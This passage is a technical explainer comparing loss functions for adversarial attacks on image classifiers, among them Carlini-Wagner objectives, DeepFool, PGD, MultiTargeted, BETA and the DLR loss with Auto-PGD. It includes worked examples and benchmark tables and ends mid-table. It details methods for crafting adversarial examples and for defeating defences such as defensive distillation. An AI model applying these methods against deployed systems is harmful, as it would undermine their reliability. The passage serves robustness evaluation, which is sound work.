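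The mistakes probably arose when the researchers converted untargeted objectives into targeted ones. The first version of their paper gives f1 as 1 − L_y and f5 as −log(2 − 2p_y), where y is the correct label. Both have the right sign, and f5 is defined whenever p_y is below 1. The natural targeted form of f5 is −log(2p_t), which reaches zero when the target's confidence p_t is one half. Reversing the sign of f1 and replacing y with t gives L_t − 1, which differs from −log(2p_t) only by a constant and so has the same gradient. But f1 and f5 performed differently in the targeted experiments, so at least one must have used another formula.

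The comparison used 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each one, the attack tried 20 values of the constant that balances distance against loss, and ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each value. The table below gives the average L2 distance of the successful adversarial examples, with the success rate in brackets.

| Objective | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
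| f1 | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f6 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

These figures come from attacks that keep pixels valid by writing each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimising w, which can take any value. Carlini and Wagner also tried two ways of clipping the pixels. With one, f2 succeeded on 74% of average targets instead of 44%, but its average distance rose to 15.06. The objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

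The distances for f2, f3 and f4 are misleading without their success rates. For average-case targets, f2's distance of 3.22 is lower than f6's, but f2 failed on more than half of those targets, presumably the ones that needed larger changes.

The losses that use raw confidences, f2, f3 and f4, had lower success rates than the others. Taking the logarithm of a confidence was enough to succeed on every instance, and f5 needed only about 3% more distance than f6 on average targets. So logits have only a small advantage over a well-chosen logarithmic loss on an ordinary network. On a distilled network, the advantage could determine whether the attack succeeds, because the confidence may round to zero before the program takes its logarithm.

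The choice of logarithm makes a large difference in the untargeted formulas. Minimising f1 gives the correct logit the usual cross-entropy weight, 1 − p_y. Under f5, the weight is p_y, which is large at the start and shrinks once the image is misclassified. For the cat photograph, the weight is 0.304 under f1 and 0.696 under f5. In the first version's comparison, the average distance was 2.03 for f1 and 1.11 for f5. Carlini and Wagner attributed the poor result for f1 to its lack of a lower limit. The attack can keep reducing f1 by moving further from the original image, so it finds adversarial examples that are very strong but unnecessarily distant.

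### One constant for the whole search

The L2 attack minimises

|δ|² + c · f(x + δ)

where |δ| is the L2 length of the perturbation. The constant c has the opposite role to the one in the L-BFGS attack, where it multiplied the distance. Here, a c of zero would leave the image unchanged, while a very large c would make the attack ignore distance and head in whichever direction reduces f most easily. Carlini and Wagner found that the best choice was usually the smallest c that still produced an adversarial example, and they looked for it with a modified binary search. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best distance for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

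A simplified example shows why a single c suits a logit loss better than a confidence loss. Suppose that only the original label and the target matter, and that the attack moves along one direction. At distance d, the target's logit is M = 10 − 10d below the original label's, so the attack succeeds at d = 1. The distance term d² has a slope of 2d, and c times the slope of the loss must exceed this all the way to d = 1. The table compares the slopes, ignoring signs and before multiplying the loss by c.

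| Distance moved | Slope of d² | Slope of f6 (logits) | Slope of f2 (confidences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 0.13 |
| just before 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

With f6, any c above 0.2 is enough to reach the boundary. Past the boundary, f6 is cut off at zero and only the distance term remains, so the search settles at the boundary.

With f2 and c = 1, the search stops after a distance of about 0.0005, where the tiny slope of the loss balances the slope of the distance term. To get past d = 0.1, it needs a c of about 81, but near the boundary that c makes the loss about 200 times as strong as the distance term. A real search has thousands of directions to choose from, and at that point the distance term, which is meant to keep the perturbation small, would have almost no effect on the choice.

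The logarithm solves most of this problem. In the same example, −log(2p_t) has a slope of about 10 at the start and 5 at the boundary, so c never has to be enormous. This is consistent with the good results for f5.

### The margin and its gradient

For an untargeted attack, the comparison inside f6 becomes the margin loss:

L_margin = max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y

The attacker raises this loss. For the cat photograph, it is 3 − 4 = −1. Its gradient is

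∇L_margin = ∇z_dog − ∇z_cat

The weights are −1 for cat, +1 for dog, and 0 for fox and truck. Unlike the weights of cross-entropy, they stay the same however confident the classifier is. Defensive distillation would not change them either, although it would change the margin to −100. This dependence of the margin on the scale of the logits led researchers to design further losses after 2020.

The earlier change that raised the cat and dog logits by 0.5 each leaves the margin at exactly −1.

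However, the zeros for fox and truck are a disadvantage, because the margin would stay the same if a pixel change raised the fox logit from 1 to 2. Once fox overtook dog, the gradient would switch abruptly from dog's logit to fox's. The attack can therefore miss an easier label, as can an attack aimed only at the runner-up.

### Asking for a larger lead

An attack with f6 stops at the boundary, where the target's logit only just equals the highest of the others. Carlini and Wagner added a number κ (kappa) that lets the attacker ask for a clearer error:

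f(x + δ) = max( max over i ≠ t of z_i − z_t, −κ )

With κ = 0, this is f6. With κ = 20, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit is 20 above every other logit. The target's confidence is then at least exp(20), or about 500 million, times that of any other label.

A larger lead makes an adversarial example more likely to transfer to another model. Two networks trained for the same task have slightly different boundaries, so an image that barely crosses one may stay on the correct side of the other. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of examples that transferred to the other rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20.

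They then used a defensively distilled network as the second model. Transfer reached 100% here too, but only at κ = 40. This broke distillation a second time, without using the distilled network's gradients. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence show that high-confidence examples from an undefended model fail to transfer to the defended one. Researchers later developed other losses specifically for transfer.

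White-box measurements of robust accuracy don't need this lead, so κ can stay at zero. A positive κ usually requires a larger perturbation, which is a disadvantage when the attacker wants the smallest one.

### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had already built an untargeted attack on differences between scores. It estimates the distance to each label's boundary and moves towards the nearest one, rather than choosing the incorrect label with the highest score. For L2 distances, one iteration works as follows.

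1. For every incorrect label k, compute the gap z_y − z_k and the gradient ∇z_k − ∇z_y, which is the direction that closes the gap fastest.
2. Divide the gap by the L2 length of that gradient. This is the distance to the boundary if both scores are linear functions of the pixels.
3. Choose the label with the smallest estimated distance.
4. Move the image by that distance along the label's gradient.

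The attack repeats these steps until the classifier's label changes, then enlarges the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

The L-infinity version of DeepFool replaces the gradient's L2 length with the sum of its absolute values. The estimate in step 2 is then (z_y − z_t) / S_t, the formula from the previous section, recomputed at each iteration. In that section's example, DeepFool would choose fox, whereas an attack on the margin would begin with dog.

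DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation in one iteration if the classifier is linear. For a neural network it is a greedy approximation, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it may not find the smallest perturbation. It still found much smaller ones than FGSM. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, its perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison favours DeepFool somewhat, because it adjusted the perturbation to each image, while FGSM used one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to cause errors on 90% of the images.

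DeepFool's main advantage over the L-BFGS attack was speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50, while their perturbations were nearly the same size, averaging 2.3% and 2.4% of the image's L2 norm.

Carlini and Wagner later found adversarial examples closer to the original images than DeepFool's. Their average L2 distances for the easiest target were 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, their untargeted attack averaged 0.32, against 0.91 for DeepFool. Their method needed many more iterations and, on the two smaller datasets, a separate attack for each incorrect label.

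DeepFool also failed on distilled networks in their tests, because the gradients of the confidences were zero. However, DeepFool can use logits instead. Multiplying every logit by 100 would multiply both the gap between two labels and the length of its gradient by 100, so the estimated distance would stay the same. The failure therefore came from using confidences rather than from DeepFool's method of comparing labels.

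### Speed on ImageNet

Cross-entropy looks like a poor choice by these results, but a 2020 comparison by Ozbulak and colleagues is more favourable to it. They ran targeted attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, and counted the iterations until it predicted the target label. They tested the gradient of cross-entropy with the target, as in the L-BFGS attack, and the sign of that gradient, as in the iterative sign method. They also tested the gradient of the target's logit alone, and a combination of two logit gradients based on the Carlini-Wagner loss with κ = 20.

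One experiment multiplied every gradient by the same constant. Another rescaled each step so that the absolute changes to all pixel values added up to the same total. The table gives the average number of iterations over 1,000 adversarial examples for each loss, so a lower number means a faster attack.

| Gradient used for each step | Same multiplier | Same amount of change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the target | 114 | 55 |
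| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target logit only | 134 | 80 |
| Two logits, Carlini-Wagner | 126 | 95 |

When all the methods used the same multiplier, the sign method was fastest because taking the sign made its steps larger. When every step added the same amount of change, the sign method was slowest and plain cross-entropy was fastest. Cross-entropy also needed the smallest total L2 perturbation. The sign method did better on L-infinity distance, which the sign step is intended for.

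Early in an attack on a confidently labelled image, cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss give the logits almost the same weights, so the advantage of cross-entropy is larger than you would expect from the formulas. Ozbulak and colleagues adjusted the weights to give the target a lead of 20 instead of using the margin's fixed weights of +1 and −1, which may explain some of the difference. The number of iterations also varied widely between images, with standard deviations from 28 to 52 in the experiment with equal amounts of change.

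They also found that calculating perturbations with the Carlini-Wagner loss took at most about 6% longer than with the fastest loss. The full Carlini-Wagner attack is slow because it runs thousands of steps for many values of c.

These experiments measured how quickly an attack succeeds on an undefended network, where even a modest loss is usually enough. Carlini and Wagner found the same with the iterative sign method on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Its L-infinity distance for average targets was 0.014, close to their own attack's 0.013, and for the easiest targets it was lower, at 0.0078 compared with 0.0092. But on distilled networks, they reported that every earlier attack failed and that theirs succeeded on every image.

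## 2018 to 2019: attacking every incorrect label in turn

Carlini and Wagner had made a strong case for using logits, but cross-entropy did better in the next influential comparison. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on their adversarially trained networks with both losses. The networks classified fewer images correctly when the attack used cross-entropy, even on CIFAR-10, where the attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss ran for ten more steps.

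| Loss that PGD used | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the correct label | 45.8% (20 steps) | 93.2% (40 steps) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 46.8% (30 steps) | 94.0% (40 steps) |

Raising κ to 50 made little difference on MNIST, where accuracy was 93.9%. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectured that PGD was a "universal" first-order adversary, based on experiments like these and the tight clustering of the final cross-entropy values. If so, a network that resisted PGD should also resist any other attack that relies on gradients. The paper did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

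Some of their other measurements fit the conjecture less well. A targeted version of PGD reduced MNIST accuracy to 92.7% in the same 40 steps, half a point lower than the untargeted attack did. They also found that the local maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, with lower loss between them. They took the similar loss at these maxima as a sign that one search was about as good as another. But the classifier can favour different incorrect labels at maxima with similar loss, and it may be wrong at one and right at another.

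By 2019, many evaluations used PGD with cross-entropy, sign steps and a fixed step size. Gowal and colleagues found these settings sub-optimal on every model they had tested over the previous year. They usually started with the margin loss, the Adam optimiser and a decreasing step size, then tuned these settings for each model. On most models, cross-entropy and the margin loss performed about equally well.

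### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, shows why a defence can be hard to judge with one standard attack. It trains a network to give similar logits to a clean image and an attacked version of it. If the logits matched for every allowed perturbation, the label would never change, but training covers only the images that the training attack finds.

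The logits can also become more similar without any gain in robustness. Suppose an attack changes the cat photograph's logits from 4, 3, 1 and 0 to 3, 4, 1 and 0, and the training penalty is the sum of the squared differences, which is 2. If the network divided all its logits by 10, the penalty would fall to 0.02, but the network would still label the attacked image "dog". The usual training loss discourages such small logits, because it falls as confidence in the correct label rises, so the outcome depends on the balance between the two terms.

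Robey and colleagues cite *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) among the evidence that attacks on surrogate losses overestimate robustness. An evaluator who suspects this problem can add steps or restarts, or aim at other labels. Changing everything at once may expose more errors, but the evaluator then can't tell which change was responsible. Isolating the effect of the label requires giving each attack the same number of gradient computations, and Gowal and colleagues designed their main comparisons this way.

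### One run for each incorrect label

Gowal and colleagues called their attack MultiTargeted. It runs PGD separately for each incorrect label t, and each run raises

z_t − z_y

For the cat photograph, the run targeting dog starts with a loss of 3 − 4 = −1, the run targeting fox starts at −3, and the run targeting truck starts at −4. The attack succeeds if any of these losses becomes positive, because an incorrect label then has a higher logit than cat.

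This is the margin loss with the incorrect label t held fixed for the whole run, even if another incorrect label later scores higher.

MultiTargeted is still an untargeted attack, because any misclassification counts as success. If dog's score overtakes cat's during the run for truck, the photograph is misclassified and the search can stop. The run for truck therefore does not need to suppress dog's score, whereas cross-entropy with truck as the target would suppress it.

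### When the starting point decides the result

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a linear classifier whose input is a single number. The attacker may move this number by up to ε in either direction. Suppose ε is 1, and a move of d changes the gaps to the correct label, cat, as follows:

z_dog − z_cat = −1 + 0.5d

z_fox − z_cat = −1 − 1.5d

Moving right raises the gap for dog, but only to −0.5 at d = 1, so the classifier is still correct. Moving left raises the gap for fox to +0.5 at d = −1, so fox is the only label that can cause an error.

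PGD on the margin loss increases whichever gap is larger. If it starts to the right of zero, the gap for dog is larger, so the attack moves right and ends at d = 1 without causing an error. If it starts to the left, the gap for fox is larger and the attack succeeds. A random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%. MultiTargeted uses one run for dog and one for fox. The run for fox moves left from any starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

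Cross-entropy does better than the margin loss with these numbers, because it gives both labels some weight and the fox gap changes faster with d. The attack moves left from any start below about 0.55, so it succeeds about 77% of the time with one random start and about 95% with two, still less often than MultiTargeted.

More restarts eventually solve the problem, but they can require a lot of computation. In a more extreme example from Gowal and colleagues, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time, so each start has about a 13% chance of success. An evaluator would need 33 restarts for a 99% chance of finding the error.

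They also tested a million random linear classifiers with three labels. They drew the weights and biases uniformly from −1 to 1, set the input to zero and allowed it to move by up to 1. Where an error was possible, MultiTargeted always found it, while ordinary PGD with two restarts found it 96.16% of the time. PGD always succeeded when both incorrect labels were reachable, but succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was.

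With more classes, ordinary PGD also did worse when fewer incorrect labels were reachable. A good classifier leaves few incorrect labels reachable, so ordinary PGD is most likely to overstate robustness on the models that are closest to being robust.

### Conditions for a guarantee

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the optimal attack on a linear classifier if the set of allowed inputs is convex and the attack runs at least once for each incorrect label. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The usual L-infinity and L2 budgets are convex, even when the attacker also restricts pixel values to between 0 and 1.

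The proof relies on z_t − z_y being a linear function of the input when the classifier is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. A run with enough steps and a suitable step size therefore reaches the maximum from any start. The largest of these maxima across the incorrect labels is also the maximum of the margin loss.

Cross-entropy and the margin loss are convex functions of the input on the same classifier. A convex function can rise in several directions, so the starting point may determine which high point PGD reaches. Ordinary PGD may still reach the highest one, in which case MultiTargeted does no better, so the theorem guarantees only that MultiTargeted does at least as well.

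The classifier only needs to be linear within the perturbation budget. Gowal and colleagues extend the argument to models whose logit differences are strictly monotonic, meaning they always rise or always fall along a given direction. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition exactly.

When the reachable logits form a non-convex set, either the margin loss or MultiTargeted can be the better attack. Gowal and colleagues show this with a linear classifier that has two inputs and three labels, and an oddly shaped set of allowed inputs. In one case, the margin loss leads to the worst input from a larger range of starting points than MultiTargeted does, but shifting the original input slightly gives MultiTargeted the advantage. The same difficulty can arise with an ordinary convex set of allowed inputs if the network is non-linear, because the network can map that set to a non-convex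 set of logits.

To see how close real networks are to linear, they compared logit gradients at 100 random points around each of ten test images. If the gradients point in nearly the same direction, the network is close to linear there. Robust CIFAR-10 networks were more linear than robust MNIST networks. Among three MNIST networks, the smallest was the most linear and the only one on which MultiTargeted did better for the same amount of computation.

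| MNIST network | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted, same computation | MultiTargeted, nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network from Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| New network of similar size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| New smaller network | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

On the two larger networks, dividing the restarts among nine labels left too few for each. MultiTargeted needed nine times as much computation to match ordinary PGD.

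### The leaderboard results

Mądry and colleagues had invited other researchers to attack their networks and published the results on leaderboards. Gowal and colleagues tested two of these networks and a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training. They tuned ordinary PGD for each network by searching over optimisers, step sizes and losses, but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed. They also tried a combined attack that added runs with the margin loss to the runs for each label.

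| Network | Tuned ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted | Combined | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.42% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.51% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.44% |

Ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted each used 1.8 million gradient computations per image on MNIST and 180,000 on CIFAR-10. The combined attack used about 11% more. Gowal and colleagues credited MultiTargeted with reducing the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.36%, but the combined attack produced that figure. On the 10,000-image test set, MultiTargeted alone was one image short of the previous record, and tuned ordinary PGD beat both.

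On the TRADES network, most of the improvement over the published evaluation also came from better use of ordinary PGD. The leaderboard listed an accuracy of 56.53% after 1,000 sign steps on cross-entropy. Tuned PGD with 50 steps and 20 restarts reduced this to 54.05%, and a much longer run reduced it to 53.70%. MultiTargeted reduced it by another 0.63 points. Tuning, steps and restarts therefore accounted for 2.83 points of the total 3.46-point reduction, although the tuning could include a change from cross-entropy to the margin loss.

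The last part of the gap was hard to close without changing the label. On four CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under ordinary PGD levelled off as Gowal and colleagues added restarts. MultiTargeted with one restart per label was a stronger attack than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. This is consistent with the one-dimensional example, where an error can exist even though few starting points lead to it.

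The choice of attack also affected which defence looked better. Xie and colleagues had trained two ImageNet networks against attacks with random targets, one a standard ResNet-152 and the other with extra layers to remove noise from its internal features. The network with the extra layers was more robust in their own tests with random targets and under ordinary untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted at ε = 16/255.

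Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra layers reduced the number of reachable labels. Attacks with random targets would then fail more often, and ordinary PGD would have more trouble finding the few labels that remained. The original result with random targets could still be correct as a measure of how easily an attacker can impose an arbitrary label, but it was a poor guide to whether an attacker could cause any error at all.

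### When cross-entropy peaks at the wrong input

In the one-dimensional example, the margin loss has its maximum at an error, but PGD may not reach it. Cross-entropy can fail even if the search is perfect, as the earlier example with ten classes showed. That example listed only confidences. Robey and colleagues also give a complete classifier, with two inputs and three labels, whose logits are

z_1 = −x_2, z_2 = −x_1, z_3 = x_1

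The original input is (0, −1), its correct label is 1, and the attacker may move it by an L2 distance of up to 0.8. The table compares the original input with the point that maximises cross-entropy and a point that maximises one of the logit differences.

| Move | Logits for labels 1, 2 and 3 | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | −1 | correct |
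| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | −0.2 | correct |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.13 | wrong |

The move (0, 0.8) uses the whole budget to lower the correct logit. The logits for both incorrect labels are then close behind it, and together these labels have most of the confidence, but neither overtakes the correct label. The move (0.57, 0.57) lowers the correct logit less but raises the logit for label 3 enough to overtake it. Label 2 falls far behind, so total confidence in the incorrect labels and cross-entropy are both lower than after the first move.

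Searching separately for each incorrect label finds the error, because the run for label 3 directly increases z_3 − z_1. The run for label 2 finds a similar error in the opposite horizontal direction. The ordinary margin loss would also work here from almost any starting point, because either incorrect label leads to an error. The example is therefore an argument against cross-entropy, but it gives no reason to prefer separate runs over the margin loss.

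A real cross-entropy attack could still find the error by accident. About 5% of the points within the budget are misclassified, so a random start may land on one, and PGD may pass through others on its way to the maximum. This is a good reason to check the label at every step. More steps from the same start don't help once the attack has settled at the wrong maximum.

### BETA and its results

Robey and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called BETA, short for Best Targeted Attack. It keeps a separate perturbation for each incorrect label t and updates each one to raise z_t − z_y. The objective is the same as MultiTargeted's, but BETA updates the perturbations in parallel and, after the last step, returns the one with the largest difference.

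They prove that for any classifier, the true maximum of the margin loss, meaning the largest value of z_t − z_y over all incorrect labels and allowed perturbations, determines whether an error exists. They describe this as an extension of Gowal and colleagues' theorem to non-linear models, but the proof for BETA assumes that the attacker has found the exact maximum, which a gradient search on a neural network may miss. Gowal and colleagues instead guarantee that the search succeeds, but only under much stricter conditions on the model.

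Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. They ran BETA with 30 steps and one restart. The models' accuracy under BETA was only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, a difference of 3 to 17 images out of 10,000. BETA was about five times faster on average.

This is strong evidence that separate runs for each label find most of the errors that a larger evaluation finds, but it is weak evidence for BETA's particular loss. A targeted version of APGD, also with 30 steps and one restart, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine models, so the comparison gives no sign that BETA's plain logit difference improves on APGD's loss. AutoAttack also includes a targeted version of APGD, with nine target labels.

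In a separate test on smaller networks, ten steps of BETA gave lower accuracy than 40 steps of ordinary PGD in 12 of 14 comparisons, and ordinary PGD was slightly stronger in the other two. BETA used more computation, because it took ten steps for each of nine labels, or 90 gradient computations in total.

They also used BETA to create images for adversarial training, but still trained the network to minimize cross-entropy. In ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy often peaks and then falls as training continues. For a network trained with ten-step PGD, accuracy under APGD fell from 44.36% at the best checkpoint to 42.62% at the last. With ten-step BETA, it fell from 44.32% to 44.12%. The best results were almost identical, so BETA's main benefit was that the developer no longer had to stop training at the right moment, but training took considerably longer.

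### Misalignment across a whole dataset

Robey and colleagues' example involves a single input and a fixed classifier, whereas the mismatch that Le and colleagues proved appears when comparing classifiers, even if an evaluator computes every maximum exactly. A small example with the margin loss shows how it arises.

Average worst-case margin loss, where lower is meant to be better, can rank a less robust model above a more robust one. For example, on ten images, model A might have a loss of −100 on one image and +1 on the other nine, for an average of −9.1 and a robust accuracy of 10%. Model B might have a loss of −1 on every image, for an average of −1 and a robust accuracy of 100%. A has the lower average because one very safe image outweighs its nine errors.

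Such reversals happen because the margin loss and cross-entropy both depend on how far the correct label is ahead of the others. An attack can't simply remove this dependence, because it gives PGD a gradient to follow before the classifier makes an error.

It is unclear how often this happens among trained networks. Le and colleagues compared a reference model with eight others on the CIFAR-10 test set, and one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference at every setting they plotted. They also produced a reversal for each of the eight pairs, but they did so by selecting a single image for each pair. When measuring robustness, it is therefore better to compare attacks by the number of errors they find, since a higher average loss may come from images that were already misclassified.

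### The cost of trying every label

A search over every incorrect label needs K − 1 runs for K classes, which is nine on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. With 200 steps and 20 restarts per label, the ImageNet search would take almost four million gradient computations for each image.

Gowal and colleagues therefore let the evaluator restrict the search to the incorrect labels with the highest logits. Using ten labels would reduce the ImageNet search to 40,000 gradient computations. Even with two labels, MultiTargeted beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation on all three ImageNet networks they tested and on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks. Researchers later developed substitutes that need less computation because they spend less time on unpromising labels.

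The shortcut loses the guarantee, because the only reachable label may rank below the cut-off. In the earlier linear example, fox ranked just below dog but needed a smaller perturbation, so a search of only the top label would miss it. An evaluator can check the cut-off by adding more labels and seeing whether accuracy keeps falling.

Le and colleagues used a similar shortcut. Their search follows a path towards each of the top three labels on CIFAR-10, the top five on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and the top ten on ImageNet. The table gives its accuracy and running time on one network per dataset, under the usual limit for each image.

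| Dataset | Search of the top labels | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.60% (4 minutes) | 55.54% (104 minutes) |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.99% (4 minutes) | 27.68% (45 minutes) |
| ImageNet | 26.80% (10 minutes) | 25.26% (50 minutes) |

The search was much faster but missed errors on 1.5% to 3.1% of the images. The omitted labels may explain only some of these misses. Le and colleagues designed the search to find nearby errors for a different threat model, in which the attacker can use more of the budget on some images than on others. The search also takes at most 16 steps towards each label and has no random restarts.

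## 2020 to 2025: losses that ignore the scale of the logits

AutoAttack came from work on another weakness in attack losses, their dependence on the size of the logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change the predicted label, but it can stop an attack that uses cross-entropy. Defensive distillation stopped attacks this way, and some later defences also produced very large logits.

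### Multiplying the logits by 20

Multiplying the cat photograph's logits by 20 gives 80, 60, 20 and 0, and makes cat's confidence about 1 − 2 × 10^−9. Most attacks run in single precision, a 32-bit number format whose largest value below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10^−8, so the computer stores cat's confidence as exactly 1. The table shows the weight that cross-entropy with the correct label gives to each logit's gradient.

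| Logits | cat | dog | fox | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | −0.304 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| 80, 60, 20, 0 (exact arithmetic) | −2 × 10^−9 | 2 × 10^−9 | 9 × 10^−27 | 2 × 10^−35 |
| 80, 60, 20, 0 (single precision) | 0 | 2 × 10^−9 | 9 × 10^−27 | 2 × 10^−35 |
| 440, 330, 110, 0 (single precision) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sign step still works with very small derivatives, but the sign of zero is zero. In the last row, every derivative has rounded to zero, so the image never changes.

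The third row shows a less obvious failure. The dog logit still has weight but the cat logit has none, so the attack favors pixel changes that raise the dog logit, whether or not they lower the cat logit. A change that raises both by the same amount now counts as progress, although it brings the classifier no closer to an error.

In single precision, the correct label's weight rounds to zero once that label's logit leads the runner-up's by about 17, and all the weights round to zero once the lead exceeds about 103. In double precision, the second threshold is about 744.

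### A network with very large logits

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, after dividing the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits, which cannot change the network's predictions, was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

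The network labelled 81.30% of clean images correctly, and 78.94% after an attack with cross-entropy and five restarts. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 40.22%, so the estimate from the cross-entropy attack was too high by at least 38.72 percentage points.

In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu plotted the gap between the two highest logits for the same network. Most gaps were far above 103, and many were in the thousands. Dividing by 1,000 turns a gap of 10,000 into 10, which leaves usable weights. On a network trained with TRADES, the gaps were all below 10, so this failure could not occur.

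The margin loss works much better with large logits. Multiplying the logits by 20 changes the cat photograph's margin from −1 to −20 and makes the gradient 20 times as long, but PGD's sign step discards the length, so the attack takes the same steps at either scale. Croce and Hein still objected that the loss depends on scale and that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

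### The DLR loss

They proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, which divides the margin loss by another difference between logits:

L_DLR = (max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits, whichever labels they belong to. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies both differences by that constant, which then cancels.

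For the cat photograph, the loss is (3 − 4) / (4 − 1) = −1/3. With the larger logits it is (60 − 80) / (80 − 20), which is again −1/3. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive when the classifier is wrong.

The denominator also affects which changes raise the loss. If the logits were 4, 3, 2.9 and 0 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the margin would still be −1, but DLR would be −1/1.1, or about −0.91, instead of −1/3. An attack can therefore increase DLR by separating one incorrect label from the other incorrect labels, as well as by closing its gap to the correct label.

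DLR avoids the mistake in Robey and colleagues' three-label example, where cross-entropy was highest at a correctly classified point with logits of 0.2, 0 and 0. Because the two incorrect labels are tied there, DLR is −1, its lowest possible value. At the misclassified point, DLR is about 0.12.

The quotient rule gives the weights on the logit gradients. While the classifier is right, let a be the correct label's lead over the runner-up and b its lead over the third label. The weights are

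- −(b − a)/b² for the correct label
- 1/b for the runner-up
- −a/b² for the third label.

For the cat photograph, a is 1 and b is 3, so the weights are −2/9 for cat, 1/3 for dog, −1/9 for fox and 0 for truck. The attack pushes the fox logit down, whereas cross-entropy pushes it up and the margin loss gives it no weight. Pushing fox down helps if dog is the easiest error to reach, but is counterproductive if only fox is reachable.

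DLR needs at least three classes. With two, there is only one difference between logits, and rescaling the logits can change its size but not its sign. A scale-invariant loss would therefore depend only on which label has the larger logit, making it the 0-1 loss, which has no useful gradient.

The targeted version replaces the runner-up with a chosen label t and changes the denominator:

L_DLR,t = (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

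With the original denominator, a run targeting fox would have a loss of (1 − 4) / (4 − 1) = −1. As long as cat ranked first and fox third, the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero. Using the average of the third and fourth logits in the denominator prevents this but requires at least four classes. The targeted losses are then −0.29 for dog, −0.86 for fox and −1.14 for truck, at either scale.

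### Auto-PGD and a comparison on 43 networks

Auto-PGD (APGD) removes the other source of error that Croce and Hein identified, the fixed step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and adds momentum, so that each move combines 75% of the newly computed step with 25% of the previous move. It may halve the step size at checkpoints, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

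APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss. It also halves it if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each reduction, the search resumes from the best image found so far. Large early steps explore the allowed set, and smaller later steps refine the best image.

Croce and Hein compared three losses on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. They ran APGD and six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy.

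| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
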